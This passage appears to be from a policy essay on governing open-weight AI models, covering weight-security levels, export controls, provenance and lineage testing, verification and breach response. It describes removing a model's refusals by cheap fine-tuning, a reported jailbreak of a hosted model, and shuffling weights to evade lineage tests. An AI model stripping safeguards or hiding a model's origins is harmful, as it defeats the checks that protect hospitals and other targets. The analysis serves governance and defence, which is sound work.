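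Governments could still use the new declaration to protect model weights. American companies serve customers from data centres abroad, including in several of the signatory countries, and a weakly guarded copy in one country undermines good security in another. The proposed working group on security and resilience, one of five, could write common rules for guarding weights.

So far the initiative's spending plans are mostly for physical goods. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed $250 million fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductors, though the outlet could not establish how much of it the government had committed. It also describes a project worth up to $50 million to verify cargo, starting in Panama, but inspecting cargo will not stop someone from sending a file over a network.

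The declaration creates no treaty obligations, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes. It also sets up no shared control list or binding export regime, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). That report forecast that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign within days, though some EU members feared that broad American rules would limit their own technology policy. France has called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026) in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

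The day after the signing, China's foreign ministry replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles around it. China's official science newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, ran a blunter headline, *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). A coalition built to reduce dependence on China can improve its members' defences, but it is poorly suited to obtaining a Chinese promise not to steal models.

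### Security levels for weights

A requirement for "adequate security" means little unless it specifies which attackers to keep out. In May 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, published a scheme that lists 38 general ways an attacker might get at model weights and sets out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it would probably stop. Many later discussions have used this scheme.

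| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Their resources, as RAND sketched them |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
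| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion |

RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights in a few closely monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and hiring outsiders to attack the defences. It judged that no company could reach SL5 at the time and that doing so would take years of research and help from governments.

Public information about how companies protect model weights is patchy. When Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025, it aimed to stop most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, but excluded state programmes and sophisticated insiders. It limited how much data could leave the systems holding the weights and required a second person's approval for some kinds of access. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale, recommending SL2 for models that could significantly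 help with cyber attacks and SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These are statements of intent, and the companies that signed the White House's voluntary pledges scored an average of only 17% for public evidence on protecting weights.

A sensible agreement would require at least SL3 for any closed model whose abilities would be dangerous without safeguards. SL3 is aimed at criminals and insiders, who are the most likely to sell or post what they take. SL4 and SL5 matter more for keeping models from rival states, and governments would probably have to pay for part of the work. Insiders deserve particular attention because they can take valuable secrets without breaking in. In January 2026, for example, a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centres while building ties with Chinese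 companies. The files did not include weights.

The required security level could also fall with time. The EU's code of practice exempts a model from its security commitment once a more capable one is available for download, because a thief would then gain little. UK AISI estimates that open models currently reach that point in cyber skills within about four to seven months. A developer that could maintain SL3 security for the first year after finishing a model would therefore prevent most of the harm that someone could do by hacking with a stolen copy, even if its defences were weaker afterwards.

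## Rules for cross-border use after weights are published

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, guarding the file no longer helps, so each government has to use its own law to deal with the people and companies that handle the copies. Export controls, the usual way to keep dangerous technology from crossing borders, mostly do not apply to published information. Of the three largest AI jurisdictions, only the EU has binding safety duties written for developers of the most powerful models, including open ones. The United States leaves open models out of its testing framework, and China is revising its export rules.

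### One model in four countries

In the hypothetical attack from the discussion of the Paris Declaration, a Chinese company publishes a model, a hobbyist in Canada removes its refusals, a Dutch firm rents out the server that runs the altered version, and a criminal uses it to shut down a Norwegian hospital. Each of the four countries has jurisdiction over part of these events.

| Country | Over whom | Under what law |
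|---|---|---|
| China | The developer | Export rules and internet regulation |
| Canada | The hobbyist | Criminal law on hacking tools |
| Netherlands | The server company | The EU's Digital Services Act; police powers to seize evidence |
| Norway | The attacker, wherever they are | Criminal law on hacking |

Only China could have acted before anyone had a copy of the weights. But its 2023 rules on generative AI were written for services offered to the public in China, not for weights published for use abroad, and they exempt developers who offer no such service.

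The hobbyist has probably committed no crime. Canada prohibits making or distributing a program designed or adapted primarily for hacking, if the maker or distributor knows that someone has used it or intends to use it that way. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime has similar wording. A model that answers every question has many uses, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that hacking was its main purpose unless the hobbyist had advertised it as a hacking tool.

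Under the Digital Services Act, the Dutch firm is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. It has no general duty to monitor its customers. Dutch police can seize the server, which would end the attack unless the criminals had another ready.

Norway has the widest claim to jurisdiction, because its criminal law also treats an act as committed where its effects occur. Finding the attacker is the hard part. Norway, the Netherlands and Canada all belong to the Budapest Convention, so Norwegian police can use a 24-hour contact point to ask the Dutch to preserve the server's data. China is outside the convention, so a request there for the developer's records would have to go through slower diplomatic channels.

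### Why export controls stop at publication

American export law requires a licence to send certain goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. The rules don't cover information that someone has "published", meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The reason is mostly practical, since requiring a licence would not stop foreigners from reading information that is already public.

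The exemption for published material makes export rules stricter for developers that distribute model weights more carefully. A company might need a licence to send a powerful model to one foreign laboratory, but not to post the same file publicly. If a developer approved each recipient and forbade them to share the weights, export law could still apply because the weights would probably not count as "published".

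The Biden administration kept the exemption when it wrote the first US control on weights in January 2025, as part of a wider rule on AI chips. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the destination. Countries in the most restricted group, which included China, could not receive such weights. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in close allies could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

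The export controls exempted open weights. They also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even above the 10²⁶ threshold, as another law firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, noted. This makes sense because there is little reason to smuggle a model when a better one is freely available. It also meant that a Chinese company could have ended the controls on American closed models by publishing the weights of a stronger one.

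In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The withdrawal changed nothing for open models. After the Anthropic order of June 2026, Tech Policy Press still described the control on weights as unenforced.

The US government could narrow the exemption for published information, as it has already done for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make gun parts. A similar exception for powerful weights would require a developer to check who was downloading them, which would end open release in the usual sense. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* opposes such controls.

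There is also a constitutional obstacle in the United States. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, because programmers use code to express ideas to one another. Weights are a harder case, since people don't write them and can't read them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unsettled whether the First Amendment protects weights, but still recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections.

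Coordination through the Wassenaar Arrangement would not close the gap. Its 42 member states agree on common lists of weapons and sensitive technology, then control them under national law. The lists exempt technology and software "in the public domain", which they define in terms very close to the American definition. Even if members added model weights to the lists, each would still let its companies publish them. Changing the exemption would require the agreement of every member, including Russia. China is not a member, so the change would not bind the country whose companies publish most of the leading open models.

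### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government can restrict the use of a closed model much more than the use of one whose weights are published. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lawfare, a US site on national security law, described this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips that train it.

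The department relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets officials tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Neither fits a hosted model well, because the weights stay on American servers and only access crosses the border. Just Security says the export rules assume "discrete transfers of static information between known parties", whereas a model answers by producing new information on demand for users who may be anonymous.

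The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified the order. David Sacks, the presidential adviser, said that a jailbreak had made the model usable as a cyber weapon. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak exposing a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. By early July the government had lifted the controls, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the US think tank FDD.

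The order took effect worldwide because one company held the only authorised copies. The day after the order, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Z.ai advertised that any business could run the model on its own hardware, regardless of borders.

### Where controls could still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint here is a place where the technology, or something it needs, still passes through a company that the government can license.

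Chips are an obvious candidate for the largest models. The compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 1.4 terabytes, and an Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory:

1,400 ÷ 141 ≈ 9.9

So it takes at least ten such chips to hold the file, and somewhat more to run it. Ten chips cost several hundred thousand dollars to buy, but a criminal group could rent them for about $50 an hour, based on the $5 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assumed for one H200. Controls on selling chips therefore do little here unless governments also control who can rent them.

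The United States has been slow to regulate foreign use of its cloud computing. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train very large models, but the rule never took effect. Because the reporting requirement was aimed at training, a group that only ran a downloaded model might never have triggered a report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found growing interest in Congress in restricting remote access to advanced chips. A US rule would move some customers to foreign clouds, so it would work much better if other countries with large data centres adopted it too.

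The remaining point of control is the developer, before release. Export law could in principle cover unpublished weights, and a government could then require a licence for the release itself. China has come closer to this than the United States.

### The domestic rules an accord would have to join

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main instrument | Voluntary framework, August 2026 | AI Act | Draft export catalogue, October 2026; rules on public AI services |
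| Testing before an open release | Not required | Required for models with systemic risk | Not required by the catalogue as reported |
| Developers covered | Those that choose to cooperate | Any that supply the EU market | Those exporting from China |
| Rules for people who alter a model | None specific to AI | Only after very large modifications | None for people abroad |

Under the framework the White House completed in August, companies can submit closed models for government review before release, on agreed security terms. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that the text rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. This wording allows an American company to submit an open model for review before publishing the weights, but does not require it to.

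Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told Axios that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, thought the exemption could unintentionally help Chinese open-source companies.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If its terms prevent an American developer from giving British or Japanese testers early access, the United States would have to rewrite them before joining a common system of testing before release.

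The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model trained with less. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

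These duties suit open models fairly well, because the developer has to assess the risks before release. The Act is much weaker after release. The Commission can order a company to withdraw or recall a model, but the company can only take down its own copy. People who alter the model rarely acquire duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally counts as a new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Retraining Kimi K3.1 Pro to undo its refusals took 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations by the earlier estimate, about 20,000 times less.

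A developer can also exclude Europe from its licence. Under the guidelines, the duties then pass to any company that builds the model into a product for the EU market. That is sensible for commercial products, but a European who downloads the model to commit a crime will not comply with either the licence or the Act.

### Whether China is closing its best models

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarises a narrower account from two people involved, who said the ministry discussed limiting foreign downloads of weights but letting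 foreign customers keep using hosted services.

On 17 July, however, Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though he also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems. Ten days later Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. Chinese officials could have stopped the release by legal or other means. Tech Policy Press concludes that they did not regard open distribution of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 as an unacceptable risk.

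China has strong reasons to keep releasing open-weight models. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research group, describes open weights as a hedge against American chip controls, a source of business for Chinese chipmakers and a way to spread Chinese technical standards in poorer countries. It expects that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance", meaning different rules for different kinds of model, rather than closing all models.

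The draft that China's commerce and science ministries published on 16 October fits that forecast. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control catalogue. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited items would include core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities.

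Beijing's proposed controls on AI exports favour open release on the whole. Most AI technology would remain free to export, and the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that exports of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. Access through websites, apps or programming interfaces would also be exempt.

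China's draft would control some transfers of the technology itself but would not restrict hosted services. This is almost the reverse of the American order in June, which cut off a hosted service whose weights had never left the United States.

The draft's reported wording leaves unclear whether developers would need a licence to release new open models. Weights are not yet public when a developer first uploads them, so if a model has a restricted skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, the first upload to a foreign site could count as an export that needs a licence, even though later copies would not need one. Almost any strong coding model can find some vulnerabilities, so officials could apply such a rule to nearly every leading Chinese release or to hardly any.

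Companies had to start registering certain transfers on the day the draft rules came out. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in the middle of the public consultation, which closed on 15 November, so MacCarthy's July statement that China was moving towards requiring models to be closed now looks too strong. A selective licence for models with dangerous cyber capabilities is more likely than a general ban.

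Requiring a license to publish model weights would be useful to an international agreement, because the licensing office would have to decide before release and could ask for test results as part of that decision. The EU already requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, but the US framework gives officials no comparable opportunity to examine an open model.

### Hosts, licences and liability

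Distribution sites that delete altered models mainly stop casual users, and they lack a clear rule about what to delete. Researchers also use models that don't refuse requests, so removing them all would hinder people who test safeguards.

Cloud companies can stop an attack under way on their machines if they notice it or someone tells them. They can also check customers' identities before renting out the many chips that a large model needs. But companies that rent out bare servers usually cannot see which model a customer runs, and inspecting every server would destroy the privacy that draws many businesses to open models. Requiring cloud companies to verify customers and respond quickly to police warnings would intrude less than requiring them to inspect servers.

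Axios reported that in 2025 the Trump administration considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches. Few companies could honestly give that guarantee, so the order might have effectively banned hosting. It would not have affected people who run the models themselves.

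Officials also weighed using the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled goods and technology without a licence. The list is poorly suited to open models because it restricts what Americans send to a listed organisation, not what they download from it. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, but both Hugging Face and US government testers downloaded its model GLM-5.2 in 2026.

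A licence can forbid harmful uses or the removal of safeguards, and large companies will usually comply because they have lawyers and something to lose. It can't stop a criminal. To enforce it, the developer would have to find the offender and sue. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, so a licence may not bind someone who got the file from a third party. GLM-5.2's MIT licence permits any change, including the removal of refusals, so it has no such restrictions to enforce.

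Liability could make developers more careful before release if victims can trace the harm to them. New EU rules on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly include software. If the hospital were in Germany, an injured patient could in principle claim compensation from a company that had supplied a defective AI model commercially. But the rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and they treat someone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. The developer would blame the defect on the hobbyist who altered the model. The hobbyist gave the altered model away and would probably be exempt, so the patient might recover nothing from either.

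An accord could close part of this gap by making developers responsible for problems they could have found before release. If a cheap and well-known method removes a model's safeguards, the developer can foresee that someone will use it. But if developers were liable for every later misuse, probably only the richest companies could afford to publish weights. An industry letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), defends open models by comparing them to open-source software, which supports most of the internet and which the US military uses. The comparison is good evidence of the benefits of openness but is weaker on liability, because a maintainer can patch a flaw in ordinary software, whereas people who want a model without safeguards will not install a safer version.

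### Countries that depend on open models

The June order made open models more attractive to governments that do not want to depend on Washington. Two days later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, Lawfare reported. American executives worried that the order, though soon reversed, would undermine Washington's efforts to sell American AI abroad, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Saif Khan, an expert quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expected much of the world to "at least on the margin, prefer Chinese open-weight models" to American frontier ones.

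A recent index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China gives some idea of how many countries are exposed. It tracks 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, including 50 to build language models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that, of the 40 that disclose their method, 17 train models from scratch, 19 start from an existing open-weight model and 4 do both. So 23 of the 40 rely at least partly on weights that someone else published. The figures do not show how many of those weights are Chinese, and they exclude private companies, which may depend on open models even more.

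In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from October, Vivek Chilukuri, a co-author of the index, describes China's draft as a possible shift away from its long support for open models. Such a shift, he writes, would affect other countries' AI sovereignty, meaning their ability to build and run AI without depending on a foreign power. Rio could keep its Qwen-based model, but if the next Qwen were closed, the city would have to stay with an ageing base model, find another supplier or pay for a hosted service that a foreign government could cut off.

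Open weights give a country only partial independence. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's approach of giving away weights and selling products and services around them to the way Huawei spread its telecoms equipment. In Europe, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, warns that uncritical use of Chinese open models replaces one dependency with another. Countries that use these models do depend on the supplier for future versions and support, but a country that holds the weights and has its own computers is still in a stronger position than one that rents access.

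These countries might accept an accord between the United States and China if its limit applied only to dangerous abilities found in testing and left ordinary language models alone. The signatories could also promise notice before tightening the limit, and give other countries' hospitals, power companies and security agencies supervised access to any model they withhold. Without such access, the limit would leave those countries buying protection from the few suppliers they had adopted open models to avoid.

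## Verifying compliance and responding to breaches

Governments gain little from a limit on dangerous releases if they can't tell whether other countries are complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that states may refuse to restrain themselves if they can't trust their rivals to do the same. With open-weight models, outsiders can examine whatever a developer publishes, but they see very little of what happened before publication or of what people do with their copies afterwards.

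| Question | Can outsiders answer it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file that testers approved? | Yes | Compare hashes |
| Does this altered model descend from a known one? | Usually, if they have both sets of weights | Lineage test |
| What can the model do? | Mostly, once it is public | Run it, modify it and test it |
| Who has private copies, and how have they changed them? | No | None |
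| Is a developer secretly training a new model? | Perhaps, if the project is very large | Evidence from chips, power use and data centres |
| Who uploaded an anonymous model? | Not from the file | Platform records and police work |

### Matching a file to its test

A hash is a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. The most common kind, SHA-256, is 64 characters long whatever the file's size. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

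Testers could calculate the hash of the model they examined and record it. After the developer published the weights, anyone could download them, calculate their hash and compare it with the recorded one. If the two matched, the published file would be the one that passed. This check costs almost nothing and is almost never wrong. It would stop a developer from submitting a weak version for approval and then publishing a stronger one.

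A hash mismatch is harder to interpret than a match, because any change to the weights changes the hash (Thakur and Khoury, 2026, *Training Leaves Traces*). The hash changes when someone compresses a model to fit a smaller computer, which does not make it more dangerous, and also when someone removes its refusals. A ban that relied on a list of forbidden hashes would therefore be trivial to evade.

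### Tracing an altered copy

Lineage tests look for traces of a parent model that survive such changes. Training starts from random weights, and later fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, so a descendant keeps much of its parent's weight pattern. Models trained separately don't share that pattern, even if they were trained on the same text.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small units in an arbitrary order. Shuffling the units and reconnecting them to match produces a model that behaves identically. If two models are unrelated, unit 17 in one should resemble unit 17 in the other no more than it resembles any other unit in the same layer. The test measures how well the units match in their actual order, then repeats the measurement many times, shuffling one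 model's units each time. If the actual order gives a better match than all of 999 shuffles, the chance of that happening with unrelated models is 1 in 1,000.

Zhu and colleagues ran tests of this kind on 210 pairs of models with the same design. They identified all 69 related pairs, even where a developer had trained the descendant on another 750 billion tokens. They also confirmed that Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, descends from Meta's Llama 2.

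Someone trying to evade detection could shuffle the units before publishing an altered model. Zhu and colleagues designed another test that first realigns the units. It still worked after they had retrained whole layers, but unlike the earlier test, it doesn't give exact probabilities. Thakur and Khoury avoid the problem by comparing quantities that shuffling doesn't affect. Their method perfectly separated descendants from unrelated models, but the language models in that experiment had only about 30 million parameters.

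Thakur and Khoury's method also needs a baseline of unrelated models with the same number of layers and the same internal width as the suspect model. With *n* such models, it can at best limit the chance of a false match to 1 in *n* + 1, so a 1% limit requires 99 models. Few unrelated models of any layer count or width are as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a government could not use this method to reach a 1% limit for a model of that size.

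*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool for routine screening that reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical 15-gigabyte model and compares the sample with 37 known base models. This takes about two minutes. In a trial on real models from Hugging Face, the tool identified the correct parent in all 13 scored cases and made no false match in 107 wrong pairings.

Zero errors in 107 attempts is a good result, but the trial was small enough that the true error rate could be almost 3%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of attempts. Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million models, so screening them all at that rate would produce more than 80,000 false accusations. The true rate is probably much lower, because the highest-scoring wrong pairing reached only 0.66 and the tool reports a match from 0.90, but nobody has yet shown how much lower.

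Sometimes investigators can only send a model questions, for example when a company may be running a banned model behind a paid service. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for this situation:

1. Choose random short prompts whose next word is hard to predict.
2. Count how often the suspect model continues them with the same token as its possible parent.
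3. Count how often the suspect agrees with a set of unrelated models.
4. Report a match only if its agreement with the possible parent is higher than with every unrelated model, by more than chance would explain.

One method for tracing which models descend from others was tested on more than 600 models, none with more than 4 billion parameters. It found 80–90% of the true descendants, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct. That is accurate enough to start an investigation but not to justify sanctions by itself, since up to one accusation in ten would be wrong. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origins.

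### What the file does not reveal

Lineage tests cannot detect distillation, because the new model starts from its own random weights. Public records of which model came from which are also poor. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier survey in which more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no documented parent. Lineage tests can fill some of these gaps, but only for published models, so they would miss a criminal group's private copy.

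Governments would have to monitor data centres instead of files to detect secret training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that goes in and out of a cluster of AI chips, which would give inspectors raw evidence of how the operator used the chips. This works only at sites the inspectors know about. For hidden sites, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis, which found that outsiders could detect a facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 similar chips, and the analysis does not establish whether outsiders could detect a site that small.

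### A check that comes after the breach

Loke and Casper argue in The Wire China that outsiders can check open weights without trusting anyone. This is largely true of the released file. If the Chinese government disputes a result from a laboratory in Nairobi, a laboratory in Singapore can repeat the test. Arms inspectors rarely have such an easy way to confirm a finding. The largest models are harder to check, because testers need at least ten expensive chips to run one and many more to look for the worst modification.

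Timing is the more serious problem. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, aims for "timely detection" of diverted material. Turning stolen plutonium into a bomb takes weeks or longer, so governments have time to act if inspectors notice the loss quickly. When a developer publishes a dangerous model, strangers can have working copies within hours, so the breach would be irreversible by the time testers had proved it.

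Later checks still have some value because a developer that expects exposure may decide not to cheat. Companies publish models to attract users, so someone will almost certainly notice a forbidden release under a company's own name, and deterrence depends mostly on the penalty. Deterrence would not work on someone who published anonymously or did not care about the consequences.

### Inspection before release

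To prevent a breach, inspectors would have to examine the model before the developer releases its weights. They could work at the developer's site or in a secure facility in a country both sides trust. They would fine-tune and test the weights there, then leave with only the scores and the file's hash.

Developers of open-weight models have less to lose from letting foreign inspectors test their weights before release than developers of closed models do, because they intend to publish the weights within weeks. The main danger is that a model fails the test. Its weights would then stay secret, but the inspectors would already have worked directly with a file that their own government might want.

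Inspectors could also learn things the developer never meant to publish, such as its training methods, how efficiently it uses its chips, or unpatched software flaws the model has found. The developer might learn the inspectors' secret test questions and train its next model to answer them correctly.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) sees this as a general problem in arms control. Access that reassures one side exposes the other's secrets, but limiting that access leaves doubt about compliance. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection. Negotiators on open-weight models could easily make a similar choice by covering published models,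 which anyone can check, and leaving out unpublished ones.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access to data centres can often replace monitoring tools that aren't ready. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments could start on-site inspections now, though these take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Martin and Kelly (2026) go further in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, arguing that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier models in ways that auditors can independently verify.

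This is plausible for a developer that lets auditors in. If another developer published a model without inspection, the breach would be obvious on the first day because the model would have no approved hash. But only the developer's own government could have prevented it. The US government showed in June 2026 that it can act quickly. Besides its order against Anthropic, it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by ARI, an American advocacy group. The Chinese government has at least as much power over Moonshot and Z.ai.

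### Why nuclear accounting does not carry over

Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on bookkeeping. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how a facility lists all its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location, and how the IAEA then checks whether the totals add up. In simplified form:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

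Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find 82 kg, 8 kg is missing, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

Comparing opening and closing stocks can reveal missing plutonium, but it doesn't work for model weights. If an employee copies the weights, the original file stays where it was, so the stocks still match. Each copy also works as well as the original and costs almost nothing to make, whereas a thief who takes 8 kg of plutonium can't copy it to get more.

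Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors used a neutron detector to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they occur. This is fair for predicting harm but too pessimistic for identifying a model. A lineage test, which checks whether one model was derived from another, is also a measurement that any expert can repeat, and it requires no on-site inspection.

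Some of the IAEA's other methods transfer better. Krawec examined 24 of them and discusses three in detail:

| IAEA method | Possible AI version | Feasibility, in Krawec's view |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information, updated twice a day | Public database of releases, research papers, leaks and chip shipments | High; researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports beyond what the rules require | Developers publish incidents and the results of hostile testing | Medium; depends on companies' goodwill |
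| Itemised list of nuclear material | Confidential list of the hardware in each data centre | Low; needs an international body with legal powers |

The public database would suit open-weight models best. If it also recorded each model's hash, known parent models and test results, a small country could look up a new release without its own testing institute.

Each country settled the details of nuclear inspections with the IAEA separately, outside the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It. An agreement on open weights would need at least that much flexibility, because a capability limit written into the treaty itself could be out of date before the signatories had ratified it.

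### How much delay a partial pact would gain

Suppose some countries stop their companies from publishing models above a certain capability, but one capable producer stays outside. The pact then delays the first open model at that level only until the outsider publishes one:

delay = outsider's lag − shortest lag of any open developer

Both lags count from the day a closed model first reaches the level. By Raschka's count in December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If those lags held, and no developer elsewhere were ahead of Amazon, the results would be:

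| Who stops publishing | When the first open model arrives | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 93 | None |
| The United States alone | Day 93 | None |
| China alone | Day 177 | 177 − 93 = 84 days |
| Both | When a third country's developer catches up | More than 84 days |

A pact without the United States would delay public access to this level of ability by 12 weeks, but a pact without China would not delay it at all. As long as the lags stayed the same, the 12-week delay would also apply to each new level of ability.

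An outsider's rate of progress might change if it suddenly became the only source of powerful open models. It would attract users and investment from around the world, which could speed up its development, but it might also learn less from studying members' published models. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a related case in which a leading country halts development altogether. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's advances. That contribution disappears as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

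A limit on publishing would have a weaker effect, because the members' laboratories would keep advancing and selling access to closed models, which outsiders could still learn from. Gan also presents an illustrative scenario, not a forecast, in which the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the halt to under six months two years later as it acquires more chips. The same mechanism would apply to open models, so an outsider with fast-growing computing power would shorten the delay each year.

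The value of an 84-day delay depends on how defenders use it. Suppose a closed model reveals many software flaws and defenders start repairing them that day. If they fix half of the remaining flaws every four weeks, 10% are still open on day 93 and about 1% on day 177. If they fix half every 24 weeks, as operators of hospital equipment or power stations might, 68% are open on day 93 and 48% on day 177. These repair rates are invented. The slower group gains more from the delay but is still badly exposed afterwards.

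For cyber attacks, a delay of a few months is therefore probably worth modest harm to diplomatic relations, provided defenders have access to the closed model from the start. Without that access, they would have to wait for the open model, just as attackers would. The case for delay is weaker for biological weapons. New vaccines and better disease surveillance usually take longer than 12 weeks, so a delay would postpone the danger but do little to reduce it.

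### Responding to a breach

Most research on verification covers how to detect violations but not how to respond to them. *How to Catch a GPU* lists as a limitation that it does not specify what response would follow a violation or what would make that response a deterrent. Suspending the agreement, the usual remedy in treaty law, would be a bad remedy for open weights because it would mean publishing more dangerous models, which would harm everyone, including the country that published them.

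| Response | Who could apply it | Where it works best |
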